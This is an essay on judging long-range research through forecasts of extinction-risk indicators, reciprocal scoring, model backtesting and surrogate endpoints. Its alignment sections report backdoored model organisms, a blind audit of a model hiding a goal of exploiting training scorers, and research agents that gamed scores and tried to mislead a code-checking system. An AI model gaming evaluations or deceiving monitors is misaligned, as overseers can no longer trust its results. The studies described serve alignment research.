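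### Indicators of a distant outcome

A prediction that would change one researcher's plan may be of little use to other people in judging the risk of extinction. Tetlock and the political analyst Peter Scoblic proposed writing clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which imagined future is emerging. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends this approach for complex problems. The questions are hard to choose, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful, tested a method for choosing them. Experts name the near-term events that would most change their estimate of a long-term risk, and researchers arrange these events in a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

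A forecaster can calculate how informative such an event would be. Suppose she puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and gives some indicator a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. The two new estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 10%, or her beliefs contradict each other. The expected shift is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

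0.2 × (30 − 10) + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4 + 4 = 8 percentage points

Suppose another indicator has a 50% chance of happening, and would move her estimate to 11% if it did and 9% if it didn't. The expected shift is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 point. The expected shift can be even smaller for a shocking but very unlikely event. If something with a one-in-1,000 chance would raise her estimate from 10% to 90%, the expected shift is only 0.16 points.

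McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a related measure, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. An indicator that settled the question would score 100%. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the share for the 20% indicator is

1 − [0.2 × H(0.30) + 0.8 × H(0.05)] ÷ H(0.10) ≈ 14%

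The 50% indicator scores about 0.2%. This measure can be used to compare people whose starting estimates are far apart. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can never have an expected shift of more than about 0.2 percentage points, however informative the indicator is.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate. The interviewers usually asked for events at three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and offered $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding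 the outcome.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question in a first round, then around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. For comparison, they also rated popular questions about AI from two public forecasting sites. Of the 13 interview questions compared, nine scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the interview questions, because the public sites aren't designed to find early signs of extinction.

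One person's opinion also had a large effect on the results. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent many people from voting, moving freely, using their money or the like. It removed 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, but the figure was 25% for one of them and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. The one with the 25% figure gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

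A separate group of 11 experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, each rated some of the shortlisted questions. They expected the questions resolving by 2030 to remove an average of only 0.6% of their uncertainty, against 5.9% for those resolving in 2050 or 2070. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a quick signal. The superforecasters rated the two sets about equally, at 1.2% and 1.5%.

The two groups can also learn different things from the same event. The researchers asked how much each event would multiply a person's estimate of the risk, and averaged the answers.

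| If this happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | × 13.4 | × 1.9 |
| By 2030, a panel of experts thinks that making a pathogen able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | × 1.9 | × 0.8 |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | × 2.4 | × 1.4 |
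| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | × 0.8 | × 1.5 |

The groups are small, and the figure of 13.4 comes almost entirely from the person who gave the hundredfold increase. But in the second and fourth rows, the two groups' forecasts would move in opposite directions. For the fourth, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the lack of a capable, aligned system to mean that nobody had built a highly capable system at all, which would make extinction by AI less likely.

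Resolving these questions won't show which group is right. Suppose two forecasters both give an indicator a 20% chance of happening by 2030. One thinks it would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, while the other thinks it wouldn't change the risk. They will get the same Brier score in 2030 whatever happens, because only the 20% can be scored then. Their estimates of how the indicator affects the risk matter most to a funder, but nobody can score those before 2100.

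Researchers can check whether people change their minds as they said they would, and the institute suggests doing so from 2030. This would test their consistency, but not whether the change was justified. It may also be hard to separate the effect of an indicator from everything else that affects an estimate. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who took a follow-up survey raised their estimates of the risk of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers thought that recent events or working through scenarios might explain this.

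In August 2024 the institute opened the questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Participants forecast four of the most informative indicators, the chance of extinction, and how each indicator would affect that chance. The series closes on 1 July 2100.

### When the condition is a policy

An indicator only has to predict an outcome, not cause it. A funder who wants to know what her own actions would do needs more than a predictor. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule requiring face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may believe that the rule would save lives and still expect more deaths if a government adopts it, because governments are more likely to adopt such rules when an outbreak is severe. Comparing the forecaster's predictions with and without the rule would make masks look harmful.

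They get round this by asking what would happen if a government brought in the policy immediately and nothing else changed. But *Forecasting*, a post by a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, objects that this is hardly forecasting any more. A world in which only that policy changes will never exist, so there will be no outcome to score.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

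Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes can't be used to score forecasts. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The process takes days, even for questions about the next century.

In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years. With no effort they would say zero, a quick search would suggest 100 million, and careful modelling would give 500 million. They can't talk to each other, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could agree on any of the three answers, including zero, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the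 careful modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

This method depends on careful people reaching the same answer, and on that answer being close to the truth. It also discourages a forecaster from using information that she thinks the other team lacks. Large teams should reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

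The first experiment tested whether the incentive works on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly told some participants that prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes, and told others that prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate, because a lottery decided its prizes.

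On the main measure, where a lower number means a smaller error, the median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The two scored groups did not differ significantly, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people scored against the panel did somewhat worse than those scored on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

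The incentive therefore seems to work for short-range questions with plenty of public data. But the instructions also told people that the superforecasters were known to be very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. People had little reason to think the panel was wrong, so the experiment couldn't show what they would do if they had good reason to doubt it.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating American deaths from COVID-19. They also estimated deaths under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They thought a strict three-week stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy.

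Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research on similar policies. In both, banning large gatherings had relatively little effect, but several later studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real orders, so the comparison can't show which was right.

Total deaths were easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had typically put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year at 5%.

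### Does the method reward shared error?

A forecaster wins by agreeing with the other team even when both teams are wrong. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model avoids this problem by assuming that each person's information is right on average and that its errors are independent of everyone else's. But people who read the same news and the same epidemiological models probably share some errors.

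A small change to the model shows what happens then. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about winning the prize, with weight π. Her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her guess at the other team's answer) ÷ (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster expects 380,000 deaths but thinks the other team will say 280,000. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she should report 290,000. A larger prize would bring her closer to the figure she believes is wrong. If she shares the other team's mistake, she won't see anything to correct, and her score won't reveal the error.

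Some participants did adjust their answers. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey after the second study, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, although they put the average difference at only 15%. When asked about reasons for departing from their beliefs, seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased.

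Reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error in the death forecasts. The same people might have been just as far off if the organisers had paid them for accuracy, because the epidemic changed a great deal after August 2020. But a score based on outcomes would have shown them in January that their forecasts for 2020 were about 100,000 deaths too low, while their reciprocal scores depended only on how well they had matched the other team.

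The objection is strongest for existential risk, where forecasters can't check later whether they all made the same mistake. The panel is trusted for its record on short-range questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk in a 2022 tournament. Reciprocal scoring can still motivate people to research a question they might otherwise guess at. A good score shows that a forecaster understands how other skilled forecasters think, but she needs some other reason to believe they are right.

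### Forecasting the past

Long-range forecasts can be scored immediately if they are about periods that have already passed. A forecaster could read a briefing, written as if in 1990, on a country she knows little about, estimate its birth rate in 2020, and have her thirty-year forecast scored the same afternoon. Such questions would test her on long-range change more directly than physics puzzles do.

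However, hindsight can leak into the test. She may not know the country's birth rate, but she knows that birth rates fell in much of the world, that the Soviet Union collapsed and that the internet spread. Someone in 1990 didn't have these facts, and she can't forget them. The person who wrote the briefing also knew what happened, and may have included details because they turned out to matter, even though they seemed unimportant at the time.

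Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, look like better subjects because most of their training data end at a roughly known date. Researchers can ask a model about events after that date and score it immediately, which they call backtesting. Leaks are still common:

- **Later training.** Developers often go on adjusting a model after the main training ends, and some of the newer material may contain the answers.
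- **Search.** A model that can search the web may find a page with an old date that someone has since updated. Even genuinely old pages can give the answer away if the search engine ranks them by what later became important.
- **The choice of questions.** Someone who writes questions from last month's news is likely to ask whether a minister resigned because she did. Deadlines can leak too. If a test in 2026 includes only questions that already have an answer, any question asking whether something will happen by 2030 must have the answer yes.

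A small leak of answers can look like forecasting skill. Suppose half the events in a test happened, and a model with no skill answers 50% every time. Its Brier score is 0.25. If the answers to one question in five have leaked to it and it gives those with certainty, its score improves to 0.20. Without leaked answers, a model would need real skill to match that, for example by picking a side on every question with about 72% confidence and being right 72% of the time.

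Since 2025, researchers have worked more on tests that avoid these problems. They can replace live search with a fixed archive of articles from before each question's date, and ask only about events that happened after the model was trained. On questions about events from May to August 2025, a specially trained model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Its long-term predictions also became more consistent with one another. Researchers can check this consistency today, since the chance of an event by 2100 can't be lower than its chance by 2050, but consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

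Another approach uses AI agents to search current news and write many questions about events that haven't happened yet. Automated checks then remove the poor questions, which is easier than writing good ones. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but researchers have to wait for them.

Avoiding leaks also limits how far ahead a backtest can forecast. A current model's training data usually end within the past year or two, so a clean test can cover only months. A thirty-year test has to use events that the training data probably describe. A model trained only on text from before 1950 could in principle make clean forecasts for the rest of the century, but it would have far less text to learn from, and whoever chose the questions would still know how the century turned out.

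## Measuring an early result in place of the late one

Besides collecting forecasts of what a project will achieve, a funder can measure what it has achieved so far, provided the early result is a step towards the goal. Medical researchers often do this. A cancer trial may measure tumours after six months, because it would take years to learn whether patients live longer. The tumour measurement is a surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, meaning an early measurement used in place of the final outcome. Statisticians have set out exact conditions for trusting a surrogate.

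### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known conditions for a valid surrogate in 1989. His definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, requires that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. For example, if a doctor already knows how a patient's tumour responded, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change her estimate of how long the patient will live.

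Prentice wrote the conditions for outcomes that happen at some point in time, such as death. Let λ(t) be the rate at which patients who are still alive die at time t, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to then, and Z the treatment group. The two main conditions are

λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The top line means that the treatment group adds no information about the risk of death once the surrogate is known. The bottom line means that the surrogate predicts death. Prentice also required any effect of the treatment on the surrogate to change the average risk of death.

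Suppose tumours shrink in 60% of patients who take a drug and 30% of those who don't. In both groups, 70% of patients whose tumours shrink are alive after five years, compared with 40% of the others. Five-year survival is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58% with the drug and 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49% without it. A researcher who knows the 70% and 40% survival rates from earlier patients can work out the gain of nine percentage points as soon as she has measured the tumours.

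Now suppose the drug also damages the heart, which lowers survival by ten percentage points whatever happens to the tumour. The tumour results are just as good, but survival with the drug drops to 48%, slightly worse than without it. The criterion fails because patients with the same tumour response now have different chances of survival depending on whether they took the drug. Real surrogates have misled doctors in much the same way.

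To check the criterion, researchers need to know each patient's treatment, tumour response and survival, so someone must already have waited for the late outcome. Even then, a trial may find no remaining effect of the drug only because it was too small to detect one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

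### Combining several early results

A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine many early outcomes into one prediction of the late one. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with an experiment that gives money to the parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether the money will help the children finish high school, but the children are still only ten. The method has three steps:

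1. Find older data on other children that include both their situation at ten (whether they were enrolled in school, their test scores and their height) and whether they graduated. Fit a formula that predicts graduation from the early outcomes.
2. Apply the formula to every child in the new experiment. The prediction is the child's surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of children whose parents received money with that of children whose parents didn't. The difference is the estimated effect on graduation.

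If the formula is a weighted sum, the estimate is the sum of the early effects, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose that in the older data, children enrolled at ten were 30 percentage points more likely to graduate, and each extra point on the test went with a 0.4-percentage-point higher chance of graduating. If the money raises enrolment by six percentage points and test scores by five points, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 percentage points.

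This estimate depends on three assumptions. One is that the people who got the treatment are comparable to those who didn't, which random assignment takes care of. Another is surrogacy, or Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early outcomes:

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

Here Y is the late outcome, S the early outcomes, X the person's background and W whether the person received the treatment. Suppose the money also gave children confidence, which helped them graduate. If none of the early measurements captured that confidence, the estimate would miss that part of the effect.

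The remaining assumption is comparability: the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the older data as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both surrogacy and comparability as requirements that this link stay constant, across treated and untreated people for surrogacy and across datasets for comparability. Comparability resembles Hogarth's condition for a kind environment, that the learning setting should match the target setting.

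Measuring more early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when a programme affects the late outcome only through the early ones. Suppose ambitious parents raise both their children's test scores and their chances of graduating. The formula will attribute some of the parents' effect on graduation to the test scores, so it will overestimate how much a programme that raises scores by coaching improves graduation.

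### Nine years of job training in six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job programme whose long-term results they already had. The programme, Greater Avenues to Independence, helped people on welfare in California find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside, the trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed their employment for nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 1.2 points.

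Athey and colleagues then tried to estimate this figure from the early Riverside results alone. They built the formula from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in the early quarters to predict employment over the full nine years. For comparison, they calculated what a researcher would conclude by assuming that the average effect so far would last.

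| Quarters of results used | Estimate if the effect so far lasts (percentage points) | Estimate from the surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first but later faded, so an estimate from the first six quarters that assumed the early effect would last was almost double the true figure. The surrogate index, using the same six quarters, came close to the true figure, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The index can be more precise than an estimate based on the real outcome because it leaves out changes in later employment that are unrelated to the early results. For earnings, the index's six-quarter estimate was $239 a quarter, and the measured effect was $249.

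This was an impressive result, but the task was easier than it sounds. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index only had to predict the other 4.4. Athey and colleagues could also use the late results to see how many quarters of data the index needed. With only one quarter, it gave 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, and a researcher without the late results would have had no obvious reason to distrust that estimate.

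The late outcomes also made it possible to test the assumptions. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of data, because after accounting for early results, being in the programme made a difference of only 0.4 points to long-term employment, well within the range of chance. But comparability failed. People in Riverside had long-term employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early results, a gap three times the standard error. The estimate was still good, perhaps because this error was small or because other errors offset it.

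Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of possible effects from the six quarters of data without assuming surrogacy. It ran from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4, so the early data alone couldn't show whether the programme helped. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched the late results of past programmes, so that researchers could use one to evaluate the next job programme.

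### Longer horizons and other fields

Bernard and colleagues repeated this kind of test on nine randomised trials in developing countries, with outcomes measured five to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they hid the late outcome, predicted it from earlier surveys and compared the estimated effect with the real one.

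The index usually underestimated the benefit. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ on the outcome), and the index fell short by about 0.05, or nearly half. Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. Their formula came from each trial's own control group, which should have made comparability easier to satisfy than with outside data. Formulas that predicted the late outcome more accurately didn't give less biased estimates of the treatment's effect, so good predictions aren't enough to show that a surrogate is safe to use. The results were inconclusive on whether the bias grows with the horizon.

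They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. This is risky for a single project because the bias varied a lot. With their preferred formula, it averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the biases follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high.

Internet companies run thousands of randomised experiments, so they can test the method far more often, although they count a shorter period as long-term. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index available after the first month gave effects indistinguishable from those on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting people by early revenue alone was no better than making no change.

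*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early estimates from a surrogate index with two-month results for 200 product experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach because most experiments find nothing worth launching. Of the changes that looked good on the index, 79% also looked good after two months, and the index identified 65% of all the changes that looked good after two months. If the 95% refers to these launch decisions, only about one change in ten looked good after two months, and a manager who rejected every change would have been right about 90% of the time.

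In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), experts from 15 online platforms reported that early and late effects seldom point in opposite directions. When they do, content quality is often involved. For example, Facebook once turned off some of its clickbait filters for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years less active. The experts agreed that a surrogate, an early measure used in place of a late one, can mislead if it is learned from one kind of change and applied to another. They also agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments.

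### Finding pandemics earlier

Research on existential risk has no long experiments of this kind, but its projects do have earlier steps. A biosecurity researcher made this point on an online forum in reply to the claim that such work lacks feedback. His group wants to detect future pandemics sooner by sequencing samples, which means reading the genetic material in them. He can already find out:

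- how much of a virus shows up in sequencing data when a given share of people are infected
- how well the method identifies known pathogens
- whether it can find a known pathogen without using any data about that pathogen
- which ways of preparing samples give the most material from human viruses.

When researchers test a detection method on a known pathogen, they can check its results against the correct answer. For example, they can remove everything about flu from their reference data, run the method on samples that contain flu, and see whether it raises an alarm. This test is easier than finding a truly new virus, because the people who designed the method know about flu, but researchers can repeat it every week.

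The effect of a laboratory improvement on warning time can be calculated. Suppose that when 1% of a city is infected, one in ten million of the genetic fragments in its sewage comes from the virus, and the method needs 100 of these to raise an alarm. The laboratory then has to read a billion fragments to detect the virus at that level of infection. If a better way of preparing samples makes the virus five times as common in the data, the same billion fragments will be enough when only 0.2% of the city is infected. If infections double every three days, they take about seven days to grow from 0.2% to 1%, so the city gets its warning about a week earlier.

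Someone else in the discussion objected that a week's warning is still a long way from a lower risk of extinction. To work out how much the warning reduces that risk, a researcher has to estimate how likely a catastrophic pandemic is, whether the improved method would catch it when nothing else did, and how much an early warning would help. If informed people's estimates of each of these differ tenfold, their estimates of the final benefit could differ a thousandfold.

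How much this matters depends on the decision. If one way of preparing samples gives seven days' extra warning and another gives three at the same cost, a laboratory can choose the better one without settling those disagreements, because they affect both options similarly. But a funder choosing between sequencing and air filters has to settle them, because filters reduce risk in a different way. Quick measurements are therefore more useful for improving a project than for deciding whether to fund it over something quite different.

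A system meant for a catastrophic pandemic can also help with flu or a smaller epidemic. How well it works in those outbreaks is a kind of late outcome, though not the one that matters most.

### Today's AI models as stand-ins

Many AI alignment researchers worry about future systems that might deceive people or seek power in ways nobody could reverse. They can't study those systems yet, so they experiment on current models. Such an experiment may take hours instead of decades, but it works as a surrogate only if what reduces a problem in today's models also reduces it in later, more capable ones. Critics say this work avoids the hardest part of alignment.

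Researchers can give a model a flaw on purpose. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. For example, they might train a model to behave well until it sees a certain phrase, then try to remove the hidden behaviour with further training. Because they planted the flaw, they know what to look for and can tell whether the training removed it. If they hadn't planted it, a clean test result could mean either that the training worked or that the test missed something.

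Researchers can also use model organisms to test the people and tools that look for flaws. In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the goal. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data.

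This gave auditors feedback they almost never get from ordinary models, much as the answers in *Thinking Physics* did for Arnold's trainees. But four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits succeed, or to be sure that the fourth team failed because of its limited access. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that develops by itself, especially in a model capable enough to hide it. Some supporters of this approach want to improve the stand-ins too, by building a harder and more realistic test whenever researchers learn to pass the current one.

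### Ten failures and a team of AI agents

Another approach is to work on faults that current models already have. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers and collaborators gave this work to AI agents. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of sticking to the truth), claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying disguised harmful requests. All ten have public benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of test questions or tasks.

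For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. Another AI system checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and shared the result with the other four. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

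The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once for each fault. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

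Chen and colleagues kept several tests back, to see whether the agents had changed the model's behaviour or just its scores.

| Test | How it affected the choice of method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per fault | The agents tried to raise these scores | Scores rose for all ten faults |
| One further benchmark per fault, hidden from the agents | Researchers used it to choose among the leading methods for the two tests below | The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults |
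| Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour over one to five turns of conversation | None | The chosen method did better for almost every fault and length of conversation |
| A model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | None | The improvement carried over |

Petri is the cleanest of these tests because nobody used it to pick a method. Petri scores also improved as benchmark scores rose, which suggests that the quick measurement reflected a broader improvement. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The surrogate index is based on a similar idea, that good results on several early measurements are less likely to be accidental than a good result on one.

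For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. The agents' lead may therefore be due more to quick feedback than to better ideas. Giving new agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

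The agents sometimes tried to raise their score without improving their method. Chen and colleagues found this kind of cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the system that checked their code. None of these attempts became a reported method, although Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

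In a further experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This setup is closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which people may rely on a weaker AI system to correct a stronger one. But the result is weaker evidence of real improvement, because this time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

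Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all of these tests are proxies for how a model would behave in real use. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect harder faults to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and expensive again. They suggest, among other things, looking for cheap, short measurements that predict the results of long experiments, as surrogates do in medicine.

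### When nobody can check the link

Surrogates in medicine and economics depend on cases in which someone waited for the late result. Bernard and colleagues could measure the index's bias only because research teams had gone back to the same people years later. A surrogate that misleads doctors can do a lot of harm, but researchers eventually find the error by looking at patients' survival, and can then correct the formula or stop using the measurement.

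Extinction research has no data that include both the early result and the late one. A researcher can measure how much a new method improves an audit score, but to estimate its effect on extinction risk she also needs to know how much each point of that score changes the risk. In the school example, these weights came from older children's records. Here she has to estimate them from theory and analogy, and no failed prediction will ever reveal a mistake. She can't test for surrogacy either. Like the cancer drug that damages the heart, a training method could make current models more honest but also better at hiding their intentions later, and the early scores could still look excellent.

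Researchers can still check some of the links between an early result and the late one. In biosecurity, they can see whether better sequencing leads to earlier warnings in the next flu season. In alignment, they can see whether methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, and Chen and colleagues propose training a system to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier ones. New models come out often enough for these predictions to build a track record within a few years. That record would cover only models that had not yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers would still have to rely on argument to extend the results to a model that could cause one.

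## The case against putting feedback first

To check the link between an early result and a late one, a researcher must already know what both are. Some critics of Arnold's approach think alignment research hasn't got that far. The most detailed criticism came from a forum member, aysja, in a comment on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*. aysja objects to making quick feedback the first requirement in a science that is just starting, but thinks that arguing against feedback in general would be like arguing against evidence.

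### A loop needs a target

In its original engineering sense, a feedback loop has a goal state, a way of checking how far the system is from it, and a way of bringing the system closer. A thermostat has all three, and so does an engineer trying to make a fan quieter, who can change the blades, measure the noise and try again. aysja argues that early science has no goal state, because nobody yet knows which quantities matter or how they are related. Most of the work is therefore thinking of new possibilities, whereas a feedback loop is a tool for eliminating them.

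The main example is Charles Darwin. When he set out on the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all naturalists of his time, that each species had been created separately and never changed. Over five years of travel, he noticed that animals differed slightly from one part of a continent to the next, and he began to suspect that species change gradually. aysja asks what feedback could have brought him to this idea sooner, when he wasn't yet considering it. On this view, the physics puzzles that Arnold started with wouldn't have helped much, because whoever wrote them had already found the right question.

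aysja concedes that Darwin used feedback in other ways. He tried to predict what the rocks would look like before he reached a place, and the habit may have helped him notice differences that other people missed. This concession weakens the example. The belief that species are fixed also gave Darwin expectations about what he would find, and the animals didn't quite fit them. He was acting, seeing results and adjusting his ideas, which is a feedback loop in the broad sense, although he had no target. So his case is a good argument against fixing the target too early, but a weaker one against getting results quickly.

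### Living with confusion

One researcher advised that people doing theoretical work should have concrete progress to show every few days or weeks. Another, aysja, replied with the example of Darwin, who spent about a year and a half trying to work out why species change after he accepted that they do. Within a few months he realised that breeders change animals by choosing which ones to mate, but it took him much longer to see that nature could do the selecting. In the meantime he read, wrote and talked to breeders, but aysja doubts that he could have pointed to steady progress.

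This kind of confusion is hard to explain, because anyone who could state the problem clearly would be well on the way to solving it. Colleagues may think the work is pointless, funders have little evidence to judge it by, and most people dislike being confused for years. A researcher who has to show results can escape the confusion by replacing her vague question with the nearest precise one. aysja thinks this is a particular danger in alignment, which has no agreed, exact definitions of intelligence, agency or deception. Someone who wonders what it would mean for an AI system to deceive a person could instead raise a model's score on an existing deception benchmark. She would have something to report, and would probably stop asking whether the benchmark measures deception.

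There is a simple way to see how much a quiet period should count against a project. Suppose that a promising line of research needs one key idea, and that the researcher has a 5% chance of finding it each month. The chance that she has nothing after six months is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

A funder who stops every project without a result at six months would therefore stop about three-quarters of the promising ones. If he waited three years, he would stop only 16% of them. Now suppose he initially thinks the project is equally likely to be promising or hopeless, and that a hopeless project never produces the idea.

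| Time without a result | Chance that the project is promising |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| 6 months | 42% |
| 18 months | 28% |
| 3 years | 14% |

Six months without a result is weak evidence, as aysja says, but three years is fairly strong evidence. The strength of the evidence also depends on the monthly chance of a breakthrough. If that chance is 1%, even three years without a result would lower the funder's estimate only to 41%, so he would learn very little from waiting.

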